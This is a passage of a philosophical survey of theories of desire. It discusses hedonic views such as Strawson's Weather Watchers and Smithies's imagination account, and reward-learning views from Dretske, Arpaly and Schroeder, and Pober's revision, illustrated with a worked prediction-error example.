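William Ratoff goes further in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* (2023), arguing that desires and intentions are both beliefs, and that deciding what to do is a way of predicting what one will do. Suppose Nora knows from long experience that she tends to get herself tea in the afternoon. She infers that she will do so today, and this belief is her intention to get some. She then asks what would most probably lead to her having tea, and concludes that she will go to the kettle. On Ratoff's view, she seems to be choosing a means but is making an inference about causes. The view is attractive partly because it needs only one basic kind of mental state and one set of rules for it. Another attraction is that it seems to follow from a theory now popular in cognitive science, on which the brain only predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors, though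 philosophers who accept that theory disagree about whether the view follows from it.

The obvious objection is that we foresee many things we don't want. A guest may know from experience that he will offend his host, but that gives him no reason to do it. Ratoff agrees, and counts only evidence that a person will bring something about as an end or as a means to an end, where the evidence itself leads him to act in the right way. This excludes the guest. But the account now relies on the idea of acting for an end, and a motivational theorist will say that wanting just is being disposed to act for an end.

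## Desire as a tendency to pleasure: Morillo, Strawson and the recent revival

The guest who foresees that he will offend his host doesn't want to offend him. A motivational theorist says that this is because he isn't trying to, and a hedonic theorist says that it is because he takes no pleasure in the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the simplest hedonic theory roughly like this:

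A creature desires that *p* if it is disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that *p*, and displeasure in its seeming that not-*p*.

The word "seeming" matters because feelings depend on what a person thinks has happened. Katie wants Ohio State to win. If they have won but she hasn't heard, she feels nothing yet. If a friend mistakenly tells her they won, she is delighted.

Part of the theory's appeal is that it distinguishes desire from a sense of duty. The father who drags himself to the school meeting is disposed to get there, as a keen parent is. Schueler and Vadas, among others, suggested that the difference is pleasure. Someone moved by a desire enjoys the thing or looks forward to it, but a person can be moved only by the judgement that it is good without doing either. If so, the father is right to say that he doesn't want to go.

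### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), holds that wanting is more closely linked to pleasure than to action. In the passage Smithies quotes, he describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground of their planet. They have sensations, emotions and beliefs, understand that they live in a world of objects in space, and are deeply interested in the local weather. But they can't behave in any way, and Strawson adds that they aren't even disposed to. We can picture one of them hoping all night for a clear morning and being glad when it comes.

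The motivational theory is an account of what wanting *is*, so it has to hold for every possible creature. One possible creature that wants sunshine without being disposed to act would refute it, even if no such creature exists. Strawson's argument therefore rests on the claims that Weather Watchers are possible and that they want things.

A motivational theorist might reply that Weather Watchers do have dispositions to act, since they would push the clouds away if they had arms. Strawson rules this out by insisting that becoming an agent can't be what triggers a thing's disposition. Without this rule, as Milligan illustrates in *Whimsical Desires*, a heap of the chemicals that make up an opera-goer would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if organised into an opera-goer. The rule seems right about the heap, but a Weather Watcher already thinks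 and feels. Milligan also allows that a paralysed person keeps his dispositions to act, which is part of what makes paralysis frustrating. The more a Weather Watcher resembles a paralysed person, the easier it is to say that its dispositions are only blocked.

The other reply depends on what counts as action. Strawson means behaviour that others could observe, so mental arithmetic doesn't count. Suppose a Weather Watcher comes to believe that silent prayer brings sunshine. Smithies says it would then have a reason to pray but no motivation to. A motivational theorist can argue that if it would pray, it was disposed all along to do what it believed would bring sunshine, so it fits the motivational definition of desire. If it thinks a moment's prayer is certain to work and still doesn't pray, it is less obvious that it wants the sun. This reply is better than the one about pressing a button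 to make pi rational, because a mind doesn't have to change much to start believing in prayer. But it assumes that Weather Watchers can direct their own thoughts, and Strawson could describe creatures that can't.

Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the case defeats the motivational theory but denies that it supports a hedonic one. He argues that if we can imagine creatures that have desires but cannot act, we can also imagine them without the ability to feel pleasure. His "Disaffected Weather Watchers" feel no pleasure, but they still set standards for the weather and notice when the weather meets them. Roughley complains that Strawson generalises from human beings, as Strawson accuses his opponents of doing, and offers only a "sense" that creatures without feelings would not desire anything. Roughley prefers Anthony Kenny's 1963 proposal that wanting is the attitude we would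 express by saying "Let it be the case that *p*", with pleasure and action as its typical symptoms. For example, office cleaners may say that they want to empty your bin, and we don't take this to mean that they are looking forward to it.

The cleaners do empty the bin, however, so a motivational theorist can also attribute a desire to them. Roughley concedes that we might not ordinarily call the state that remains in the Disaffected Weather Watchers "wanting". If a creature neither does anything about the weather nor minds how it turns out, it is hard to see what makes its "let it be sunny" a wish for sun and not just a prediction or an entry in a table.

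The philosopher David Chalmers has described Vulcans, the reverse of Strawson's creatures, who are conscious and active but never feel pleasure or displeasure. They may want to advance science or help the people around them, but they take no joy in achieving these goals. Pallies (2025), in *Hedonic Subjectivism*, compares three people collecting rare flowers. One has the ordinary hopes and frustrations. Another behaves in the same way, but has only the experience of someone placidly watching a film shot from where she stands. The third is a Vulcan. Pallies doubts that anyone can name a feeling the Vulcan has that makes success good for her when it isn't good for the film-watcher. But he takes no side on what desire is, and he allows that Vulcans want things in the sense of having goals and working towards them. If both the Weather Watchers and the Vulcans want things, then neither acting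 nor enjoying is necessary for desire, which is a reason to prefer a holistic theory.

### Whether wanting requires consciousness

Strawson has a second argument for the hedonic theory. He holds that only a conscious being can have states that are *about* something, as a desire for sunshine is, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire.

Strawson claims that only a being equipped to have experiences can like, fear or believe anything. A desire need not itself be an experience, though. His character Louis likes sunshine even in a dreamless sleep, when the liking doesn't feel like anything. Strawson also imagines two machines without experience that answer personal questions, one kindly and the other heartlessly, and says that we don't think the first is really kind, because there is nobody there. He says of the general principle, "I am expounding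 an intuition, not offering an argument."

The intuition is widespread, but Strawson himself points out a difficulty. Much of what goes on in us when we see or calculate is unconscious, and we are inclined to count some of it as mental. A creature with no experience could have physically similar processes, and Strawson would have to say that they are mental in us but not in the creature. He admits that this position "feels rather unstable". The same difficulty arises for Nora's standing desire for tea, which can steer her towards the kettle while she thinks about something else. A functionalist will ask why a creature that felt nothing, but was steered in the same way, would not also have a desire.

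The hedonic theory gives a shorter argument for Strawson's conclusion that only conscious beings have desires. If wanting is a tendency to feel pleasure, a creature that can't feel anything can't want anything. Smithies accepts this and also infers that nobody can define desire by its causes and effects without first defining pleasure that way, which he thinks is probably impossible. But the argument assumes that pleasure is always felt. Carruthers denies this, citing evidence that the gut sends signals about sugar and fat to structures deep in the brain, where they act as rewards without the eater being aware of them. If these signals are pleasures, a hedonic theorist need not accept Strawson's conclusion. Pallies, by contrast, uses "pleasure" only for pleasant experience.

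### Morillo: pleasure as what makes us act

While Strawson tries to separate desire from action, Carolyn Morillo arrived at a hedonic theory by asking what causes action. In *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990), she argued in roughly this way:

1. Desires genuinely explain actions, so a desire must be something distinct from the action it explains.
2. Episodes of pleasure are events in the brain, in which its "reward system" releases the chemical dopamine.
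3. These same events, together with beliefs, start our actions.
4. So episodes of pleasure do what we say desires do, and desires are episodes of pleasure.

Step 1 is an objection to the motivational theory. If wanting tea were only being disposed to get tea, then "Nora got tea because she wanted it" would explain little, like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it tends to cause sleep. In the rest of the argument, desire is a natural kind to be located in the brain.

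Step 2 is the weak one. It rests on evidence that the reward system is active when people feel pleasure, and that stimulating it with drugs or electrodes produces pleasure. But we would find the same thing if the reward system were only one of the usual causes of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that it is only a cause, including drugs that give pleasure without acting through the reward system and rats that still seem to enjoy tastes after losing their reward systems. If it is only a cause, Morillo's own method counts against the hedonic theory, because what starts our actions is not pleasure.

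Even if the brain science had supported Morillo, her conclusion would fit only some desires. An episode of pleasure is soon over, but a person can want a different job for years, including while asleep. The pleasure also has to come before the action it starts, so it must be pleasure at the thought of tea, not pleasure in drinking it. Moore had already described this pleasure and had taken it to be a cause of the desire.

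### Which explains which

When the tea arrives, Nora is pleased, and it seems natural to say she is pleased *because* she wanted it. Wayne Davis and Timothy Schroeder both hold that pleasure normally comes from the satisfaction of our desires, on balance, and perhaps also represents how well they are being satisfied, as a fuel gauge represents how much petrol is in the tank. Since a cause is distinct from its effect, and a representation from what it represents, they conclude that desire can't be pleasure.

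This is a serious objection to Morillo, who identifies desires with pleasures. It is weaker against the simple definition, because a disposition is distinct from the event that manifests it. We say that a glass broke because it was fragile, although fragility is just a disposition to break, and we could likewise say that Nora is pleased because she was disposed to be. But this is the kind of thin explanation criticized in step 1, and Schroeder offers a fuller one.

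Unexpected pleasures are awkward for both sides. Suppose Nora turns a corner and enjoys the smell of jasmine, which she wasn't hoping for. Davis and Schroeder have to find an earlier desire that the smell satisfies. The simple definition implies that she wanted to smell jasmine all along, since she was already disposed to enjoy it. Roughley makes this look absurd with his example of pleasures available only on Alpha Centauri. We may be disposed to enjoy them, but we can't be said to want them, because we have no idea what they are. A hedonic theorist has to add, at the least, that people want only what they can think of.

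The hedonic theory also risks circularity, because many philosophers define pleasure in terms of desire. Heathwood, in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, says that pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire, so that to be pleased that it is raining is to want it to rain while believing that it is. On the simple definition, wanting tea would then be a disposition to want tea while believing that one has it, which doesn't explain what wanting is. A theorist could define pleasure and desire together, as Stalnaker did with belief and desire, but pleasure would then no longer be more basic than desire.

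A hedonic theorist needs an account of pleasure that doesn't mention desire. John Locke's would work, since he took pleasure to be a simple feeling that we know only by having it. But Sidgwick couldn't find a feeling common to all his pleasures, and he concluded that pleasures are just the experiences that are desirable in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) suggests that such failures prove little, because trying to inspect a pleasure may weaken it. Gilbert Ryle's account wouldn't help, because he thought that enjoying an activity was being absorbed in it with no inclination to do anything else, and an inclination is too close to a desire.

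Smithies attacks Heathwood's definition with the case of Barbara, who is watching a strange sport on television in a bar. She is depressed without knowing it and feels completely numb. When the barman offers to change the channel, she asks him not to, hoping that she will start to enjoy the sport. She wants to be watching and believes that she is, yet she isn't enjoying it. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something merely in the sense of being disposed to try to get it from being genuinely attracted to it, and he could say that Barbara's desire is of the first kind. But according to Pallies, Heathwood describes attraction partly as a tendency to view the thing "with pleasure or gusto". Pleasure would then be part of the account of the desire that was supposed to explain pleasure.

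Carruthers points out that a person who finishes a dull job is pleased to have finished, but doesn't want the finishing to go on, or to start another job. Kinakin (2026), in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, argues that defining pleasure by desire conflicts with representationalism, a popular theory on which what an experience is like consists wholly in what it represents. On that theory, when we try to attend to our experience of honey, we find only the honey's sweetness. But if a mouthful of ice cream is pleasant because we want that very experience and are aware of having it, we must be able to attend to the experience itself. This matters only to people who accept representationalism, and they could give that up rather than the definition.

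These arguments raise serious problems for the best-known definition of pleasure in terms of desire. Smithies admits that they don't rule out a more complicated definition, but he treats pleasure as basic because nobody has yet produced one that works.

### Pleasure in what we imagine

Smithies's own theory is the most developed recent version of the hedonic view. In December 2025, Pallies listed the paper, *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, as forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. Smithies says there that to want something to be so is to take pleasure in it, or be disposed to, when you imagine it. Displeasure at imagining that it isn't so also counts as wanting it.

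Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that we are moved by the pleasantness of an idea, so a man may seek a hero's death because he likes to imagine it, though he expects the dying to be unpleasant. According to Roughley, Christoph Fehige proposed in 2001 that to want something is to be disposed to enjoy imagining it.

Smithies moves from believing to imagining because of people like Charlotte, who would love to see that strange sport again, but only as long as she doesn't know whether she will. She would lose interest if she learned either that she was going to see it or that she never would. So she isn't disposed to be pleased when it seems to her that she will see it, or displeased when it seems that she won't. Yet she wants to see it, and the thought of watching it pleases her now.

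In earlier work with Jeremy Weiss, Smithies took painful longing to show that feelings of desire are not always pleasant. He now thinks that longing mixes pleasure and pain. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Helena loves Demetrius, who doesn't love her. She takes pleasure in imagining that he does, and it hurts her that he doesn't. The pleasure also has to be *in* the thing imagined. If a quirk of your nerves made your toes tingle pleasantly whenever you imagined rain, that would not mean you wanted it to rain.

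Smithies gives three arguments for the theory. One concerns how we know what we want. To find out whether a friend wants another glass of wine, you have to ask her or watch what she does. In your own case, you can think of having another glass and notice whether the thought is pleasant. On Smithies's theory, the pleasant thought is itself an occurrent desire for wine, so when you notice it you are noticing the desire. On the motivational theory, the pleasant thought is only a sign of a disposition to act, and you would have to infer the desire from it. Krista Lawlor accepts that we often learn what we want by inference. Smithies objects that we would then only postulate our own desires and never experience them.

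He seems right about the wine. Lasting desires are more difficult, because a pleasant thought about moving to the country may show only that you had a bad day at work. To learn whether you want to move, you have to see whether the thought still pleases you next week, which is a lot like gathering evidence. Roughley thinks any theory that defines wants by how we *would* feel makes self-observation the main way to discover them. He adds that such wants could not move us, and that only our beliefs about them could. Smithies has an answer for desires we are feeling now, but his answer for other desires is weaker.

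Another argument starts from the premise that wanting something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to pursue it. If you prefer gin to vodka, you have a reason to order gin, though you have a far stronger reason not to if the gin has petrol in it. The radio man's disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios, even when he could do so effortlessly. Smithies concludes that he doesn't want the radios on, and that the missing element is pleasure in the thought of it. To take pleasure in something is to view it favourably, so a desire presents its object as good, but without requiring a concept of goodness. This makes the theory similar to the evaluative one.

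Scanlon and Derek Parfit reject the premise because they think reasons come from what is worthwhile about a thing, not from our wanting it. Combined with the theory, the premise also has the strange consequence that someone who enjoys imagining a rival's disgrace has some reason, however slight, to bring it about.

The last argument for the theory is that it handles the counterexamples to the motivational theory, in which the radio man has motivation without desire and the Weather Watchers have desire without motivation. Smithies adds a version of Lewis's madman who finds pain just as unpleasant as we do, but the unpleasantness makes him prolong it, so he keeps his hand over a flame. The motivational theory implies that he wants the pain to continue, but Smithies finds it more plausible that he wants it to stop. Smithies's view is easy to accept if the man just leaves his hand there. If he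 also buys candles and cancels his appointments so that nobody will interrupt him, it is at least as natural to say that he wants the pain even though he hates it.

Smithies even allows that the Weather Watchers' feelings might have no effects. Desires could then exist without explaining anything, contrary to Morillo's starting assumption.

### Too many desires, too few, and animals

People enjoy imagining things that they apparently don't want. For example, a man with a job and a family might like to picture himself living alone in the woods. Smithies replies that the man probably does want this a little, though it would be misleading for him to say so, because that would suggest a desire strong enough to act on. In other cases people enjoy the imagining rather than what they imagine, as when someone enjoys the fear and disgust that a horror film provokes.

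The reply about the woods is convincing. The one about horror films depends on whether we can tell the two pleasures apart. Suppose a reader savours the heroine's death at the end of a tragic novel. If we decide that the reader's pleasure is only in the imagining because she obviously doesn't want anyone to die, we are using what she wants to classify her pleasure, when the theory needs to use her pleasure to determine what she wants.

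Fred Feldman raises the opposite problem. Bob wants beer, but his car has broken down, so he has to walk a long way to the shop in the hot sun. He seems to want to take the walk, but he doesn't enjoy it or the thought of it. Smithies suggests that Bob may take pleasure in the walk *as a means*, since he would be annoyed to find a parade blocking the road and pleased to find a way round it. If Bob feels nothing of this sort, Smithies says that he doesn't want to walk. Bob might say, "I don't want to, but I need to if I'm going to get some beer." Smithies treats Feldman's other example, a man who does his duty without any pleasure in the thought of it, similarly. The man acts because he believes it is right, not because of any desire. This means rejecting, as McDowell does, the Humean view that every action needs a desire.

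Depression is a harder case. Smithies says that Barbara is still disposed to enjoy the game and that her illness only masks the disposition, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. This explanation works if her depression lasts a month. But if she felt nothing for ten years and still wanted her children to do well, we would need some way to tell a masked disposition from one she has lost. Smithies concedes that this is hard to explain, but says the difficulty affects accounts of dispositions in general.

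Smithies says that animals can imagine with their senses, for example by picturing food, so they can have desires without abstract thought. They also don't have to be pleased *that* they are imagining it. A recovering alcoholic can take pleasure in the idea of gin without being glad to be having the idea. For Smithies, rats whose raised dopamine makes them work for food they seem to dislike are in the same position as the radio man.

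He accepts that creatures too simple to imagine anything have likes and dislikes but no desires. A lizard that moves out of the shade because it dislikes being cold would not want to be warm unless it could picture being warm. The simple definition avoids this result because a lizard can be pleased at being warm without being able to imagine it beforehand.

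## Desire as what drives reward-based learning: Dretske, Schroeder and the revised theory

A lizard that can't picture being warm can still learn where the warm rocks are. If it climbs onto a rock and finds it warmer than expected, its brain changes slightly, making it more likely to climb that rock again. Reward theorists explain desire in terms of this kind of learning. On their view, the lizard wants to be warm if its brain represents warmth and uses that representation to drive the learning, whether or not the lizard enjoys being warm.

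### How a reward teaches

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, the theory's best-known defenders, give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. He steps back when he sees his partner approach, then his partner smiles and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds to the smile by releasing a positive learning signal, seeing his partner approach will be a little more likely to make him step back next time. He need not notice any of this. *The Reward System Theory of Desire* (2018), a blog post that quotes their account at length, describes the general pattern. One mental state causes another, and the brain then releases a signal that makes the first more likely to cause the second in future, makes it less likely to, or leaves the likelihood unchanged.

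The signal can change more than movements. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* describes a 2001 experiment in which Bao, Chan and Merzenich played rats a tone and then stimulated the midbrain cells that release dopamine. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised itself to process tones of that frequency better. Blocking the dopamine receptors there prevented this change. This is why reward theorists speak of a learning signal and not just of rewards that make us repeat an action.

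What counts as a positive signal depends on what the learner expected. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, explains this with an example about weather forecasts. Suppose that on Monday you think there is a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday you think it is only 60 per cent. You could wait until Saturday to find out how good Monday's forecast was, but you can already lower it in the light of Tuesday's. Computer scientists call this method temporal-difference learning. Applied to rewards, it uses a quantity called the reward prediction error:

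*prediction error = reward received + γ × future reward expected now − reward expected a moment ago*

Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of the error to its old expectation.

Suppose a monkey sometimes sees a light and gets a sip of juice shortly afterwards. Let the juice be worth 1, γ be 0.9 and the fraction be one half. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the monkey expects nothing beforehand, and there is nothing more to expect once the juice has come. On the first occasion, the light means nothing and causes no error. The juice is a complete surprise, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the expectation that goes with the light rises from 0 to 0.5. On the second occasion, the light itself produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the error when the juice arrives is down to 0.5. The expectation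 rises to 0.75, then 0.875, and eventually gets very close to 1. The errors then look like this:

| | When the light comes on | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Juice comes with no warning | no light | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Light comes on, then juice | 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Light comes on, but no juice | 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found much the same pattern in monkeys' brains. In an experiment that Pober describes, monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first they pressed both levers erratically, and their dopamine cells fired in a burst when the juice came. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the burst came when the light blinked instead. When juice that a monkey expects fails to come, these cells fire less than they do at rest. Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued in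 1997 that the cells signal a prediction error. Some neuroscientists now dispute this, but Pober thinks they are challenging only where in the brain the calculation happens, not whether the brain predicts rewards.

### What makes something a reward

In the example, we chose to make the juice worth 1. Computer scientists who train a program by reward also choose what earns it. But the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield point out, in a passage Haas quotes, that nobody awards an animal points for eating an apple. The taste of the apple is a sensation like any other, and the animal's own brain must somehow treat it as a reward.

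Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an animal's desires determine what rewards it. He was trying to show how desires can explain behavior when events in the brain seem to fully explain why the muscles contract. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, introduces this problem by asking why his arm moved when he turned on his computer. Dretske replied that we can also ask how the brain came to be wired so that those events make the muscles contract. A hungry rat presses a lever when a light is on and gets food, which strengthens the link between seeing the light and pressing. The food would not have done this if the rat had been full. So the rat's desire for food helps explain why its brain is now wired to press the lever when the light comes on, though a purely physical event triggers each press.

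Dretske claimed that desires determine which outcomes drive this learning, but he did not offer a complete theory of desire. Schroeder, who wrote his dissertation under Dretske, went further and said that this is what desires *are*. As Pober interprets Schroeder, a desire is the standing arrangement of the brain that makes the learning happen, as a lamp's wiring makes it light when someone presses the switch. That arrangement can explain the learning, and neuroscientists can study it. If a desire were merely a disposition to learn, the rat's wanting food would be nothing more than food's tending to strengthen what led to it, and Dretske's explanation might seem as thin as Morillo thought the motivational theory's explanations were.

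### Schroeder's argument

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Schroeder takes desire to be a natural kind and looks for what lies behind its familiar signs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A single system in the brain is the common cause of the action, the pleasure, and some of the shifts of attention that we associate with wanting things.
2. This is the reward system, in which representations of the world act on dopamine cells in the midbrain.
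3. The system's output is a signal that drives learning. Pleasure and movement are among its effects in other parts of the brain.
4. So to desire *p* is to have a capacity to represent *p* that is connected to the system in such a way that representing *p* as so helps to drive the signal.

Schroeder disagrees at step 3 with Morillo, who thought that the system's activity was pleasure itself. Part of the evidence for step 1 is that the dopamine cells connect to brain areas that start movements. Parkinson's disease, which destroys these cells, provides more. In a passage that the blog post quotes, Arpaly and Schroeder say that people with the most severe forms of the disease have given scientists a chance to find some other system that can drive action or produce joy, but that "no such systems have come to light."

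A shorter argument for the same conclusion starts from the ordinary meaning of "reward". To reward someone is to give her something she desires, so if learning theorists have discovered what rewards are, they have also discovered what it is to desire something.

The theory handles some cases that were difficult for the motivational theory. The widower can do nothing about his wife's death, but on this theory he still wants her to have lived, because being convinced that she had would produce an enormous signal. A sleeping person also wants things, because her brain keeps its connections while she sleeps. The father who goes to the school meeting out of duty wants to do his duty if signs that he has done it act as rewards for him, though he may not want to sit through the meeting. Pober adds that the theory implies he would feel a little better when such signs appeared. Piper complained that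 philosophers credit people with desires on no evidence except that they acted. The theory can answer this complaint, because scientists could in principle test whether the father has this desire.

### Strength, aversion and pleasure

On the reward theory, a desire is stronger the more that representing its object as so affects the calculation of the learning signal. Suppose Nora's brain assigns 0.6 to having tea and −0.4 to waking her boyfriend with the kettle, and she expected 0.1 overall. Ignoring any later rewards she now expects, if she makes the tea and wakes him, the signal is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1, and whatever led her to the kettle gets slightly stronger. If she had wanted tea only half as much, the signal would have been 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.2.

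The strength of a desire is not the same as the size of the signal. If Nora has tea at four every day, she fully expects it, so the signal is zero, but she wants that cup no less than one a friend brings her unexpectedly. A harder case for the reward theory is a football fan who reacts far more strongly to a late goal than to reading that fewer children died of malaria last year, but who would say, and show by how she votes and spends her money, that she cares more about the children. Reward theorists can say that a newspaper report gives her only a weak representation of what she wants. Otherwise they must conclude that she is wrong about what she cares about most.

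The theory explains aversion in the same way, with punishment in place of reward. To be averse to *p* is for the representation of *p* to act as a punishment, which weakens whatever led to it. Arpaly and Schroeder think that separate systems handle rewards and punishments. This lets them distinguish a student who wants praise from one who dreads blame, even if both revise for the same number of hours. The motivational theory has trouble explaining the difference, since both students are disposed to do whatever will earn good marks.

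Schroeder makes a bolder claim, that pleasure represents how well our desires are being satisfied. He thinks it represents a net gain compared with what we expected, and that it misrepresents this when we enjoy a daydream. A person who feels joy may object that she isn't aware of any such thing. In a review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire*, Behme replies on his behalf that someone can be conscious of the water around her, and so of the H₂O, without being aware of it *as* H₂O.

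Katz, who reviewed *Three Faces of Desire* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises two better objections. One is that the dopamine signal, from which pleasure is supposed to get its content, carries very mixed information. It responds to unexpected rewards and news of rewards to come, but also to novelty and uncertainty. In one study, 14 per cent of midbrain dopamine cells fired in response to unpleasant things such as pain. The other is that Schroeder says nothing about pleasures that we fully expect. In the table, once the monkey has learned what the light means, the error when the juice arrives is zero, so if pleasure tracked this signal, the monkey should enjoy the light and not the juice. Looking forward to a holiday is sometimes the best part, but Nora enjoys her four o'clock tea every day without its ever being better than she expected. Schroeder could give up this account of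 pleasure and keep his theory of desire, but he would then need another explanation of why we are pleased to get what we want.

### Constituting something as a reward

*In Praise of Desire* (2014), which Schroeder wrote with Arpaly, restates the theory. To have an intrinsic desire that *p* is "to constitute *P* as a reward", and to have an intrinsic aversion to *p* is to constitute it as a punishment. Arpaly and Schroeder use the verb "constitute" because, on their theory, nothing is a reward in itself. Juice is a reward for a monkey only because of how the monkey's brain responds to representations of juice.

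Arpaly and Schroeder also say that the reward system must respond to representations of *p* in a way that *directly* raises the chance of a positive signal. Without "directly", the theory would imply that the monkey wants the light for its own sake, since the light also comes to drive the signal. According to Katz's summary of the earlier book, a representation amounts to an intrinsic desire when it would still drive the signal without its links to representations of other things. If the light stopped predicting juice, it would soon stop driving the signal. Juan's partner's smile is probably somewhere in between. Pober suggests that Juan wants the smile as a form of approval, and wants approval for its own sake.

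This version of the theory implies that Quinn's radio man doesn't want radios on, because merely being disposed to turn them on isn't a way of treating anything as a reward. Pober points out in a footnote that we can change the example. Suppose the man's reward system produces the right kind of signal when a radio comes on, but he still takes no pleasure in having it on and sees no point in it. The theory now implies that he wants the radios on, yet he is almost as baffling as before.

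In *In Praise of Desire*, Arpaly and Schroeder base a theory of morality on desires, so they need desires to be more than impulses to act. On their view, a person has good will if she intrinsically desires the right things. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains how they apply this to Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who protects Jim from slave-catchers although he believes Jim is somebody's rightful property. They suggest that Huck wants everyone to be treated with respect, and that this desire makes his act praiseworthy whatever he believes. If desires were only impulses to act, it would be hard to see why acting on one should reflect well on him.

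The reviewer objects that the theory amounts to a kind of psychological egoism, because everyone acts for a reward to herself. But the reviewer misunderstands "reward". A mother whose brain treats her daughter's recovery as a reward still wants only the recovery, just as she does on the hedonic theory.

### Creatures that cannot learn

The theory implies that a creature that can neither move nor feel might want sunny days. Suppose that the sun comes out just after such a creature has been thinking about triangles, and that this makes it a little more likely to think about triangles again. The creature feels no better for the sunshine and would do nothing to bring it back, so it is hard to see how it is in favour of the sun.

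Neil Sinhababu, blogging as Neil the Ethical Werewolf (2005), describes a similar case in *Is "desire" a natural kind term?* His Creatures of Habit have reward systems like ours but only ever make unintended tics. They make a tic more often if it happens to come before something their brains treat as a reward, but they never do anything *in order to* get the reward, even when they believe they could. He also describes the reverse case, the Unconditionable, who are born able to do everything we have to learn. They go after things and are delighted to get them and frustrated when they don't, but no signal ever strengthens or weakens their habits. Sinhababu thinks it is obvious that the Unconditionable have desires and the Creatures of Habit do not. He concludes that desire has no hidden essence, because its essence is to cause action and pleasure.

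Schroeder can reply that whatever moves the Unconditionable only resembles desire, as a clear, drinkable liquid that wasn't H₂O would only resemble water. A comment under Sinhababu's post suggests why this reply is less convincing for desire. Suppose psychologists found that all human beings are prone to the gambler's fallacy, so that we all expect black after a long run of red at roulette. It would be parochial to deny that a species much like us but free of this mistake had beliefs, and just as parochial to deny that the Unconditionable want things because they don't learn as we do. The Creatures of Habit are less of a problem for Schroeder, since he can say that they have wants but can't act on them, like a paralysed person, although a paralysed person usually minds not getting what she wants.

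Someone whose learning has failed would be a more realistic test, but the theory's implications depend on how it failed. If the dopamine cells still fire as they should but the rest of the brain no longer changes in response, the theory can say that the person still has desires. According to Katz, Schroeder thinks that a signal is a reward signal because it follows the rules for signals of that kind, and this one would. If instead all the cells that produce the signal have died, no representation can drive it, so the theory implies that the person wants nothing, even if she asks for water and thanks the nurse for bringing it.

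Arpaly and Schroeder would say that there are no such people, because those who lose their reward systems also stop acting and feeling. The Notre Dame reviewer of their book supports them with evidence that rodents engineered to have no working dopamine system starve unless someone feeds them or stimulates them with caffeine. But the reviewer notes that every desire may need dopamine to lead to action even if some desires are located elsewhere in the brain, just as a broken pen stops a person from writing without taking away what she wanted to write. The reviewer suspects that judgements about what would be best produce desires of a different kind, and that we use these when we control ourselves. The reviewer admits this is speculation, but the medical evidence doesn't rule it out.

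### Changing the subject

The most common objection to reward theories is that they describe something other than desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Bratman's 1990 criticism of Dretske and 2006 commentaries on Schroeder's book by Andrew Brook and Noa Latham as versions of this objection. Reward theorists respond by treating desire as a natural kind.

Katz makes the complaint more specific by looking at the word "reward", which psychologists use for whatever strengthens the behaviour that came before. Katz says the Oxford English Dictionary has no example of this sense before twentieth-century behaviourism. An ordinary reward is something that a person deserves or works for, and it changes what she does later because she consciously expects another. The shorter argument, that rewards are what we desire and learning theorists have discovered what rewards are, therefore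 switches between two senses of the word. This seems right, and it means that the theory can't be established from the meaning of "reward" alone. The objection doesn't affect the longer argument, which is about the brain.

Katz also objects to what the theory says about hunger. How much a child wants a bread roll depends on how hungry she is, but Schroeder's intrinsic desires are stable states that don't come and go with appetite. So he says that she intrinsically wants her blood sugar and similar quantities, which her hypothalamus monitors, to stay at certain levels, and that she wants the roll only as a means to this. As Katz says, it is a stretch to claim that this is all a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake. She has probably never heard of blood sugar. Schroeder could answer that people often don't know what their intrinsic desires are, but his theory is then very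 far from the one we started with, on which wanting a roll was an obvious case of desire.

The theory also reinterprets familiar experiences other than hunger. According to Katz, Schroeder ultimately holds that desires are never conscious. Smithies thought that when you notice how pleasant the idea of another glass of wine is, you are noticing your desire for it, but on Schroeder's theory you are noticing one of the desire's effects.

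### Pober's revision

According to the blog post, desires are states of the reward system, but Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. In their account, a desire drives learning. The post proposes instead that a desire is what learning changes, a state that assigns some importance to *p* and that rewards can often strengthen or weaken. Jeremy Pober's Revised Reward Theory (2024) makes a similar change and develops it much further.

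The formula contains both the reward received and the reward expected. Pober says that Arpaly and Schroeder tie desires to what our brains treat as rewarding when we get it, whereas he ties them to what our brains predict will be rewarding. He illustrates the difference with two examples. Marge has never eaten frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. She tries them to be polite, loves them, and orders them from then on. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. The original theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer hadn't wanted a Milky Way for years. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge always wanted something more general, such as food that tastes like chicken, and didn't know that frog legs would provide it. They can also say that Homer wanted a certain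 taste and had a false belief about where to find it. Pober grants that this is possible, but the natural account is that Homer badly wanted a Milky Way and that Marge came to want frog legs after she tried them.

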